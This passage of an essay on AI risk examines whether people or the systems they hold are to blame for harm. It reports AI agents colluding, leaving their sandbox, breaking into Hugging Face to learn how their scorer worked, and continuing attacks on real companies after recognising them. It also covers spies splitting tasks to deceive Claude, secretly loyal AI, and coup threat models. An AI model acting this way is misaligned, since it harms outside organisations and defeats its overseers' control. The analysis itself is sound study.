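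The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, poison, germs or hacking. He also worries that extreme examples make bad policy, just as lawyers say that hard cases make bad law. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks the world is already moving towards easy nukes, but a lack of past growth in small groups' destructive power wouldn't rule out a sudden discovery that increased it.

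Audrey Kurth Cronin's *Power to the People* (2020) examines deadly inventions that did spread. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, and companies sold it for mines and tunnels. It was cheap and easy to carry, and anarchists and nationalists soon used it to bomb European and American cities. The Soviet Union developed the Kalashnikov rifle for its army and then shared it with allies. Factories in many countries copied it, and it became the usual weapon of insurgents because it was simple and hard to break. Cronin argues that rebels and terrorists have usually gained more from accessible weapons like these than from the most advanced ones.

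Both inventions gave millions of people destructive power, and some of them used it, as the formula predicts. But civilisation survived, because one bomb or one rifle could kill only a limited number of people and governments had time to respond, for example by controlling the sale of explosives. This is consistent with Bostrom's hypothesis that a weapon threatens civilisation if it is extremely easy to use and does moderate harm, which might mean the loss of a city, or if it is moderately easy to use and does extreme harm. Dynamite was easy to use, but the harm it did was far smaller than the loss of a city.

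The Kalashnikov's history also shows that a weapon's spread alone doesn't explain how much people kill. Finland has armed its conscripts with a rifle based on the Kalashnikov since the 1960s and has had no insurgency. The rifle did most of its damage where people were already fighting or had reasons to start.

### Watching every holder

If a weapon is too easy to make and some people can't be deterred, Bostrom thinks the state would have to stop them before they act. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems would examine the recordings and send anything suspicious to an officer, who could call the wearer or dispatch the police. At about $140 per person per year, watching the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of its economic output. Some states might refuse to watch their citizens, so he thinks the world would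 also need a global authority strong enough to make them.

The obvious objection is that whoever ran this surveillance system would be more dangerous than most of the people it watched. A government could use it to find every dissident before they could contact each other. Bostrom accepts that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government guided by a bad ideology might stay in power permanently. The same worry arises when a small group controls powerful AI systems.

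He replies that designers could require several independent parties to approve any use of the system, and could limit what each official can see. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a much worse one begun in panic after the first city was destroyed. Even if the project made tyranny more likely, he thinks that risk might be worth accepting to prevent the destruction of civilisation. He doesn't claim to have shown that the benefits outweigh the dangers.

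Bostrom's best argument is the one about panic, since frightened people do accept powers that they would otherwise refuse. But the formula applies to years as well as to holders. If a surveillance system has a 1 percent chance each year of falling into the hands of a tyrant, the chance that it will do so within 69 years is about 50 percent. Requiring several parties to agree lowers that chance only as long as they stay independent, and a tyrant's first step would be to replace them with friends. The system would also do little about the nine states that already have nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks that better control at home could make conflict between states worse, as it did when modern governments learned to tax and conscript whole populations.

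For now, he suggests narrower measures. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous organisms, and a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that not everyone would need their own machine. He warns that such measures would protect against only some of the dangers, and perhaps only for a while. But they would give far less power to the people doing the monitoring.

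## AI attacks with and without a human attacker

A nuclear missile goes where someone has aimed it, but AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task over many steps, can also find their own targets. In 2025, spies chose organisations to attack and used agents to break into them. In 2026, other agents broke into companies during safety tests, although nobody had asked them to attack real targets.

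### Spies with a coding assistant

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that someone was using Claude Code, its programming assistant, to break into other organisations' computers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

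People chose the targets and decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to go further with stolen passwords, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at speeds no person could match. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack.

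That percentage shows who did the work, which is a poor guide to who was responsible. If a man tricks a locksmith into opening a house so that he can rob it, the man is responsible for the burglary, even if the locksmith does most of the work. The operators deceived Claude in a similar way. Its developers had trained it to refuse harmful requests, so the operators claimed to work for security companies that were testing defences, and they gave it small tasks that each looked harmless. A team of human hackers would have known what it was doing, and one of them might have refused or told someone.

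The harm in this case depended more on who held the tool than on the tool itself. A security company with its client's permission could use the same assistant in much the same way and leave the client safer. Without the assistant, the group could have hired more hackers, as governments did before there were AI agents, because Anthropic describes it as well resourced and professional. It would probably have worked more slowly and attacked fewer organisations at once. So the campaign was misuse, and Claude amplified it. A few amateurs would be a different case, because they might have no way into a chemical company without an agent. Anthropic thinks less experienced groups could now attempt attacks on this scale.

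Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's account. Security companies that report an attack usually publish traces of it, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, so that others can check the story and look for the same people. Anthropic published none, so outsiders can't verify the 80 to 90 percent figure or the link to China. Anthropic also sells Claude, and argues in the same report that defenders need it. But it admits that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. If Claude did less than Anthropic says, the spies did more, so the doubts don't weaken the case against them.

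Anthropic banned the group's accounts over ten days, warned victims and the authorities, and improved its software for spotting such attacks. Other groups kept trying, and a catalogue of research on malicious software lists 37 labels like GTG-1002 under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse.

### A test with impossible tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well the agents could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart from each other and off the internet. Some of the tasks, about 30 to 40 percent according to ExploitGym's developers, were impossible because the flaw didn't lead to the text.

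Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, many of them stuck on impossible tasks, found a way to leave each other messages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board around the time the attack began quickly joined in, so not all of the 500 that took no part had refused.

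No person had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they had little to gain from it. They had already used a shortcut to work out the correct answers within hours. But they believed that OpenAI's scorer would read their records and reject any answer they hadn't reached through the intended flaw. The scorer made no such check, so they could have submitted their answers and passed. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 gave some interest in the scorer as a reason, and 21 mentioned helping their fellow agents.

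Hugging Face's own investigators thought the agents were after solutions to the test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. This may differ from METR's account only in emphasis, since 89 of METR's 100 agents also mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. Neither account suggests that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face. They gained control of parts of its systems, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to such tests. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

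The agents didn't want to hurt Hugging Face, but many wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task. One added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another had doubts until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it took as permission. A few declined, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted one.

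OpenAI instructed the agents to use only the specified flaw. The agents understood the instruction, and many of them looked for ways to appear to have followed it. This differs from the danger Wiener described, in which a machine does exactly what its owner asked but the owner forgot to specify something.

METR's counts are rough. The records were so long that the investigators had AI agents read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that the model misled the investigators.

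Another company running the same agents on the same tasks behind the same barriers would probably have had the same break-in, but one that monitored its agents' reasoning might have prevented it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate was made in hindsight, and the alert would have helped only if the team had acted on it.

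Changing the tool would also have helped. If OpenAI had given the tasks to human security experts, most would have reported that some of the tasks were impossible. A few might have cheated, but it is hard to imagine hundreds of them breaking into another company to find out how the tasks were graded. As with the drunk driver, either change could have prevented the harm.

OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran the model with the software and standing instructions that surround ChatGPT. This remedy doesn't fit neatly under technology or people, because the people running the model change its surroundings but not the model itself. A hundredfold reduction would leave 7 of 700 agents attacking. Those seven might have given up, since METR thinks the group managed things that no agent could have done alone, or they might have been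 enough to succeed.

### A simulation with an open connection

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations across six of those runs. The earliest incidents dated from April.

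In these tests, Claude had to break into a made-up company and find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions said that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left the internet connection open. Claude came across real systems without having to escape the test environment, mistook them for part of the exercise and attacked them.

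Three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, and each time it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. In two of those runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program that ran on 15 real computers. It noted early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An unreleased model broke into one company, later concluded that the company was real, and stopped without anyone telling it to.

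If an actor is handed a loaded gun and told it is a stage prop, we don't blame him for the first shot, but we do blame him if he sees that the man he shot is bleeding and fires again.

The substitution test also gives different answers for different moments. If Anthropic and Irregular had closed the connection, the same models would have attacked only imaginary companies. A more careful model would still have reached the real ones, as the unreleased model did, but it would have stopped sooner. Stopping sooner matters because Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage when it got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. We can't rank the models from these cases because each faced a different test.

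Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. This seems right about how Claude reached the real systems, but less right about the four runs in which Claude recognised a real company and kept attacking it. Anthropic also concedes that a person would probably have realised from the effort Mythos 5 put into publishing its program that this was no longer an exercise.

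### The case for blaming people

People who blame the developers can point to behaviour that OpenAI rewarded in training well before July. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to its research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and the code that would grade them, and that training reinforced this behaviour. Agents also sent each other unauthorised messages more often, which OpenAI believes resulted from training them to work together.

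OpenAI then tested the agents on tasks that its models had never solved. These made up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI let some agents put enormous effort into these tasks, left out safeguards that its customers get, and wasn't running its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning.

OpenAI also had warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service, but the leaders who dealt with the problem didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, and OpenAI resumed the tests within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. At first, OpenAI didn't recognise the attack as its own. According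 to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), it found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes much the same case in a lawsuit he filed against OpenAI in November 2026. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese news report, the suit calls the danger foreseeable and accuses OpenAI of ignoring warnings. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times but made only 27 cases public. As IBTimes UK points out, this doesn't mean 80 attacks succeeded, and no court has tested the claims.

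Anthropic's breaches fit the same argument, since neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked whether the connection was closed. In the espionage campaign, people intended the harm from the start. Blaming people is also more practical, because nobody can fine an agent or make it compensate Hugging Face.

The independent analysis of the attack is 91 pages long (Fortune, 2026), but OpenAI limited what it could cover. The investigators couldn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI handled the incident. The public therefore has an outside account of what the agents did but must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of what its staff did. This could easily lead readers to focus more on the agents' faults than the company's.

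### The case for blaming the systems

The best argument on the other side is that careful people would have faced the same behaviour. OpenAI had tested the barrier around its agents, but the agents got past it through previously unknown flaws. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions ruled out the kind of cheating that led them there. METR adds that other companies' agents have also set up unauthorised message boards. If agents at different companies behave similarly, replacing the staff at one company won't get rid of the behaviour.

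OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the attack mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

Careful developers also can't avoid the risk by refusing to run such tests. They don't know what a new model can do until they test it, and at both companies the harm happened during those tests. A developer who skipped them would release the same model without knowing about the danger.

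The weakness of this argument is that both companies have admitted to lapses, so neither is an example of a careful holder. The closest example came on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. According to the Californian complaint, as IBTimes UK describes it, another agent got out of its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. This incident supports the argument because the stronger security didn't stop the agent. But the complaint also alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes and that the training run continued for another two hours before anyone stepped in.

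Even if the argument is right, it excuses the companies less than it may seem to. A fault in a gun can excuse the shooter because someone else usually made the gun. OpenAI had trained the model, written the instructions and launched the agents, so it can't excuse itself by blaming the agents' behaviour. The substitution test can show that this behaviour was one of the causes, but the same company was responsible for the agents and for the test.

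The distinction will matter more when someone other than the developer uses the agent. Suppose a small business tells an agent to find cheaper suppliers, and the agent breaks into a competitor's records. The business owner didn't train the agent and can't inspect it, so most of the blame belongs to the developer if any careful customer would have had the same trouble. The spies were also customers, but they lied to Claude to get its help. A customer's intent to cause harm therefore still matters a great deal. It matters even more if the customer wants power over a country, because agents that always obey would then be the danger.

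### What the companies did next

OpenAI withdrew the research model and paused part of its training of new models. It now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After one of the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training agents to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. These measures change how both people and agents behave, which makes sense if either could have prevented the attack.

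Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. Nvidia agreed in September to buy the company for $12.93 billion. According to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in November that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI was "close to zero", and defended open models as part of the answer to AI's risks. The attack provides little evidence for or against his estimate.

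Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it first found signs of trouble, and began contacting the three organisations four days later. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (OECD, 2026) reports that the company also halted some AI training for a time and reorganised its safety work. In September, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case, missed by the July review, of an Anthropic model getting into outside systems without permission.

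The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate not only what agents did, but also whether particular training runs taught the behaviour and whether a developer's remedies would work. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees about the same access to its systems as its own risk assessors have. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish their findings on risks and incidents without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions. Such access could fill the gap that OpenAI's restrictions left, at least at Anthropic.

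In the California case, Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end what he calls a public nuisance, and to impose a $2,500 penalty on each of two OpenAI entities for every violation he can prove.

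## A small group in command of obedient AI

AI that always follows orders would be very useful to someone who wanted to overthrow a government, even though it would not have broken into Hugging Face, as the agents that did so were acting against their instructions.

### Why a coup needs other people

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership detained Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. They formally controlled the army and the KGB. But the special forces who were supposed to storm the Russian parliament held back, some tank crews joined the crowd outside, and the coup collapsed within three days.

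In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) start from the fact that people who seize power have always needed soldiers to take buildings and officials to keep the country running, any of whom can refuse, leak the plan or change sides. They think that if AI systems did this work, a very small group or even one person could stage a coup, including in an established democracy. They have in mind future AI that matches or beats the best human experts at skills such as strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking.

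The need for helpers can do a lot to protect a country from a plot. As an invented example, suppose a plot needs twenty officers, and each has an 80 percent chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty agree is about 1 percent (0.8^20). If AI replaces seventeen of them, the chance that the other three agree is 51 percent.

In practice the protection is weaker than this, because officers watch each other and the twentieth will probably join if the first nineteen have. Human soldiers have also carried out many coups and massacres. A plotter therefore gains more from AI the more likely his own people were to refuse him. An elected president gains a great deal if his officers take their oath to the constitution seriously. AI adds little for a general whose troops adore him.

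### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues name three developments that would make such a coup more likely. One is AI that is openly loyal to whoever runs an institution. A president might replace officers and civil servants with systems that take orders only from him, and each replacement could look like an ordinary way to save money. By the time he gave an unlawful order, few people who could refuse it would be left.

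Another danger is AI with a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, could train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve its customers. Military robots running that model might pass every security test, then turn on the government after the army had deployed them. The plotters might not need many robots, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army waited to see who would win. And if companies use AI to build their next models, a model with a secret loyalty could pass that loyalty on to them.

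The last is exclusive access, where a few people in a company or government might have a far stronger system than anyone else and could set thousands of copies to work on planning, propaganda, hacking or new weapons. They wouldn't have to replace the army first, since they could gain power gradually until they were able to take the rest by force. This is the opposite of Bostrom's worry about too many people having dangerous tools. Keeping a dangerous system from the public reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but gives those who still have it a bigger advantage over everyone else.

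The substitution test gives much the same result here as it did for the drunk driver, because changing either the person or the tool could prevent the coup. A president who doesn't want to be a dictator won't use loyal machines to overthrow anyone, and a would-be dictator who has to rely on human soldiers may fail, as the plotters did in Moscow. But a ruler whose human guards would never refuse him would be just as dangerous as one with robots, so the danger comes from complete obedience, which AI may make much easier to get.

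### Rules, audits and several suppliers

Most of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose for AI companies would limit how fully AI obeys. They recommend that companies write rules forbidding their models to help with a coup, train the models to follow those rules, and audit them for secret loyalties. They also want companies to share their strongest systems with several parties, so that no small group has exclusive use of them. They recommend that governments set out how officials may use advanced AI, oversee the companies that build it, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

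Buying robots from several suppliers works better against some plots than others. Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance of having built in a secret loyalty. With three independent suppliers, the chance that all three have done so is about 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one has is about 14 percent, nearly three times the chance with a single supplier. If a few battalions are enough for a coup, adding suppliers could increase the risk. It reduces the risk only if the other suppliers' robots, or human soldiers, would resist the disloyal ones.

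If AI must refuse unlawful orders, someone still has to decide which orders are lawful. After a disputed election, two people may claim to be president, and an AI army would have to obey one of them or neither. Whoever wrote its rules would in effect have helped choose the president. The safeguard that Schlesinger supposedly arranged against Nixon had the same weakness.

Still, machines that reliably refused plainly unlawful orders would be safer than many human armies, whose members may be frightened or ambitious. The design of the AI matters a great deal, and so does the timing of the rules. A leader who doesn't yet know whether he or his rival will control the machines has a reason to accept limits that bind them both, but he has much less reason once he is in control.

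### What is known about Grok

Nobody has staged a coup with AI, but there is some evidence of how easily people inside a company can change what its model tells the public. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users on his social network X. Like other chatbots, it works from a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company that apply to every conversation.

Early on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed that prompt, and Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa even when they had asked about something else. xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke its policies, in a statement quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Newsday (2025) reports that an employee made the change. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide'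 Glitches* (2025), xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its review process, and it promised further checks. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) adds that xAI had given the same kind of explanation for an incident in February. xAI has since published Grok's system prompts.

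On another occasion Musk intervened openly. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and afterwards Grok's answer was low fertility rates, one of his own concerns (WBUR, 2025). *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in July xAI also told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased.

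The New York Times tried to measure the effect of such changes. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, under the different system prompts xAI had used over time. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times as finding that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

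It is well established that a few lines of text could change a popular chatbot's political answers within hours, that one such change escaped review, and that an answer Musk had publicly complained about soon changed to match his view. It isn't established who made the change in May or whether Musk knew about it. Some answers moved left, which suggests that xAI had only rough control over Grok's politics.

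People noticed the change in May because it was so clumsy. If the employee had told Grok to be slightly kinder to one politician, and only when a user asked about him, the change might have gone unnoticed for months. Publishing the system prompt makes such a change harder to hide, but a company can also instil a preference through training, which leaves no written instruction for outsiders to find. Auditors would face the same problem with secretly loyal robots, though that is a far more extreme case.

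### Obedient and disobedient AI

Musk could change Grok's answer because Grok follows its instructions. It would have been harder to make a model match one man's opinions if it kept its own view no matter who instructed it, but also harder to correct the model if that view was wrong.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned AGI may overpower everyone. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so it would have a reason to acquire them and to stop people from interfering. An aligned AGI, which tries to do what its designers or users want, would give those people more power than any earlier technology has given anyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that "no human can be trusted with that amount of power". The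 experiments on power are too small to support that claim, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because one untrustworthy person with that power could be enough to do the harm.

Philosophers have challenged the claim that a misaligned AGI would seek extreme power. Nathaniel Sharadin argues that a moderate amount would serve many goals about as well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that developers have strong reasons to give AI open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, and that more power nearly always helps with these, while a goal such as having fun tonight requires only a limited amount. Another objection is that an AI might have no overall goal, only habits that worked in training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that seeking power could be one of those habits. They don't consider the matter proven, and they accept that an AI with limited goals, or one that doesn't plan,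 might be less dangerous.

The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that a completely aligned AGI by definition does whatever its operators want, so they can use it to dominate other people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think an AI could be aligned without being a weapon, depending on whose goals it serves. An AI that serves three executives would give no weight to anyone else's interests, but if it serves everyone who has moral claims, nobody is left out for it to harm.

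In practice, though, they think several methods of alignment raise the risk of misuse. Developers commonly train models on feedback about their answers, from people or, in a method called constitutional AI, from another model. This makes a model more helpful and honest, including to someone who wants to make a poison. Developers also train it to refuse such requests, but users keep finding ways to trick it, and a small amount of further training can remove the refusals. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI acknowledged that the method makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".

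In representation engineering, researchers identify patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to, say, honesty or seeking power, and then strengthen or weaken them. The same technique that makes a model more honest can make it lie. Corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it and change its goals, has a similar drawback, because someone who takes control of the AI can give it their own goals.

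These methods differ in who can abuse them. Anyone with an account can try to trick a chatbot with clever wording. Retraining it takes more access, which some companies sell. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internal workings, which usually only the developer has, unless someone steals the model or the company publishes it. The people best placed to use an AGI for their own ends are therefore its developers, or a government that can threaten them.

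An AI built to serve everyone is a limited safeguard, because anyone able to retrain it could make it serve them instead. Barring everyone from retraining it would prevent this, but it would also leave no way to fix a mistake in its goals.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung nevertheless argue that reducing one risk needn't increase the other. Alignment comes in degrees, and some degree of it may keep an AI from taking over without giving anyone fine control of it. An AI might also stay aligned with its holder's original goals after he changes his mind, which would disrupt many long plots. They recognise that this could go wrong, because the AI would then be pursuing goals that nobody still held. Partial alignment could even leave people exposed to both risks, if it were good enough for one catastrophic misuse but too weak to prevent a takeover.

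They have more hope for research on robustness, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when users attack it or circumstances change. This gives nobody a new way to steer the model, although a very robust model with badly chosen goals would be hard to redirect. They also favour control methods, which aim to keep an AI safe even if it is misaligned, such as by monitoring it. They want better governance most of all, because slowing a race between companies or having outsiders assess a model before its release would reduce both risks. Their argument is strongest here because the race has no obvious connection with obedience. They examined only a few methods and call their conclusions about them speculative.

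The two dangers could also arrive together. In a comment on the forum post *AI-enabled coups*, a reader argued that someone who uses AI to seize power makes it easy for a misaligned AI to take that power for itself. The plotter has to trust his machines with the takeover, and he can't easily use people to keep them in check, since the point of the plan was to do without people. The reader added that if the machines handed power back to him, that would be good evidence that they were aligned. The risk of losing power to the machines might deter a sensible plotter, but only if he has doubts about his AI.

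### People who blame the holder and people who blame the machine

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* argues that people are the danger. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote it in reply to a declaration, signed by many AI researchers and executives, that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They argued that anything a rogue AI might do is far more likely to be done much earlier by a "rogue human" with AI's help. They also thought the greatest risks in the history of technology came from people who used it to gain power and wealth. The executives who signed were in a good position to do the same, and the rules they proposed would have strengthened that position.

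The prediction about timing has held up in a narrow sense, since the spies used Claude in 2025 and the attacks on real companies that nobody had asked for came in 2026. But less than a year separated them, so a government that planned to deal with misuse before thinking about misalignment would have had very little time.

More recent writers tend to reject the choice between people and machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a catastrophe doesn't require a conscious or hostile AI. It treats misalignment, harmful use, organisational failures and competition as separate routes to disaster, and points out that evidence for one step on a route isn't evidence for the others. For example, a model's escape from a test shows that containment can fail, but not that people would be unable to recover.

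To find out why people disagree about AI risk, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse what guests said on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview programme, between 2018 and March 2026. They extracted each speaker's conclusions and the reasons behind them, then grouped the reasons. These are some of the arguments about existential risk, with the number of speakers who made each:

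| Argument | Outlook | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is human misuse, since AI has no will of its own | Optimistic | 8 |
| AI mainly amplifies existing social and economic harms | Optimistic | 4 |
| Misaligned superintelligence pushes humanity aside | Pessimistic | 12 |
| A few organisations or states use AI for authoritarian control | Pessimistic | 7 |
| Malevolent people use AI to cause a catastrophe | Pessimistic | 3 |

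Someone who thinks the danger lies in people may be either calm or alarmed about AI. The eight speakers in the first row think AI is a tool, and take this as a reason not to fear that it will end humanity. The seven who fear authoritarian control are alarmed because they also think people will direct the AI. Davidson and colleagues agree with the seven. "The danger is in people" is therefore a poor summary of anyone's position unless we also know how much power the speaker thinks those people could get.

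Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find where they differed. Of the disagreements that didn't depend on another disagreement, 40 percent were about what causes what, 26 percent were about what will happen, and only 11 percent were about values. For instance, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop defences as it does. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and says extinction would leave no second chance.

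LeCun also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so that nobody keeps a decisive lead for long. If he is right, the danger of exclusive access largely disappears. He would be wrong if one company could use its AI to improve that AI and so pull further ahead each month. Evidence could settle this disagreement.

The study has obvious limits. One interviewer chose all the guests, so the number of speakers who make an argument is weak evidence of how many experts accept it. Language models also did most of the sorting. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but checking that a speaker gave a certain reason is easier than judging which of his disagreements is the basic one.

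### Losing control without a usurper

In the scenarios discussed so far, a person or a machine ends up in charge. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if nobody tries to take it and every AI does what its owner asks.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument starts from the same dependence on people as the argument about coups. Governments have looked after their people partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Companies need employees and customers, and culture has depended on people to create it and pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues think this need has kept large institutions roughly in line with what people want, and that it will weaken as AI takes over the work.

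Suppose workers pay 80 percent of a government's taxes. A general strike would soon force it to negotiate. If AI companies pay nearly all the taxes instead, the government can ignore a strike but has to listen to the companies. Some states that live on oil revenue already have this problem, since they can pay their police without relying much on their citizens.

This can happen even if nobody wants it. A bank manager might prefer to have people approve loans, but if her rivals' machines do it faster and more cheaply, she will have to follow them or lose customers. A minister who keeps human advisers may find that better-advised countries outmanoeuvre his own. By the substitution test, the harm is structural, because a different manager or minister, or a different but equally obedient AI, would change very little.

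This is a serious objection to treating the question as a choice between the tool and the holder. It also limits what solving alignment could achieve, because an AI that perfectly serves its owner would still help him compete. People could still resist in some ways, such as voting to tax machines or to reserve certain decisions for humans, and using AI to organise and to notice what they were losing. Kulveit and colleagues fear that these defences would weaken too, since a state that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to respect their votes.

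The hardest part to establish is that the loss would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that delegation alone doesn't disempower people, who may still be able to overrule an AI or replace it. A town that lets a computer run its traffic lights can switch back to police officers next week, but switching back would be harder after forty years, when nobody remembered how to direct traffic and every lorry depended on the computer. We don't know how many institutions could reach that point without anyone objecting in time.

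### Rules for models and rules for companies

Legislators face a version of the same dispute when they decide which AI developers a law should cover. They can base coverage on traits of the model, such as the amount of computation used to train it, or on traits of the company, such as its revenue or research budget.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for the second approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They consider training computation a poor guide to risk. Developers can improve a model by letting it reason longer when it answers, or train a small model to imitate a large one, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than one above it. Much of the danger also depends on how well the company guards its research from theft, how it uses its models internally and what it does when staff raise concerns,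 none of which is a property of any one model.

The main weakness of company-based rules is that a small company might build something dangerous. This becomes more likely as techniques spread and computing gets cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach makes the most sense while the strongest AI comes from a few very rich companies, which is also when a coup through exclusive access would be easiest.

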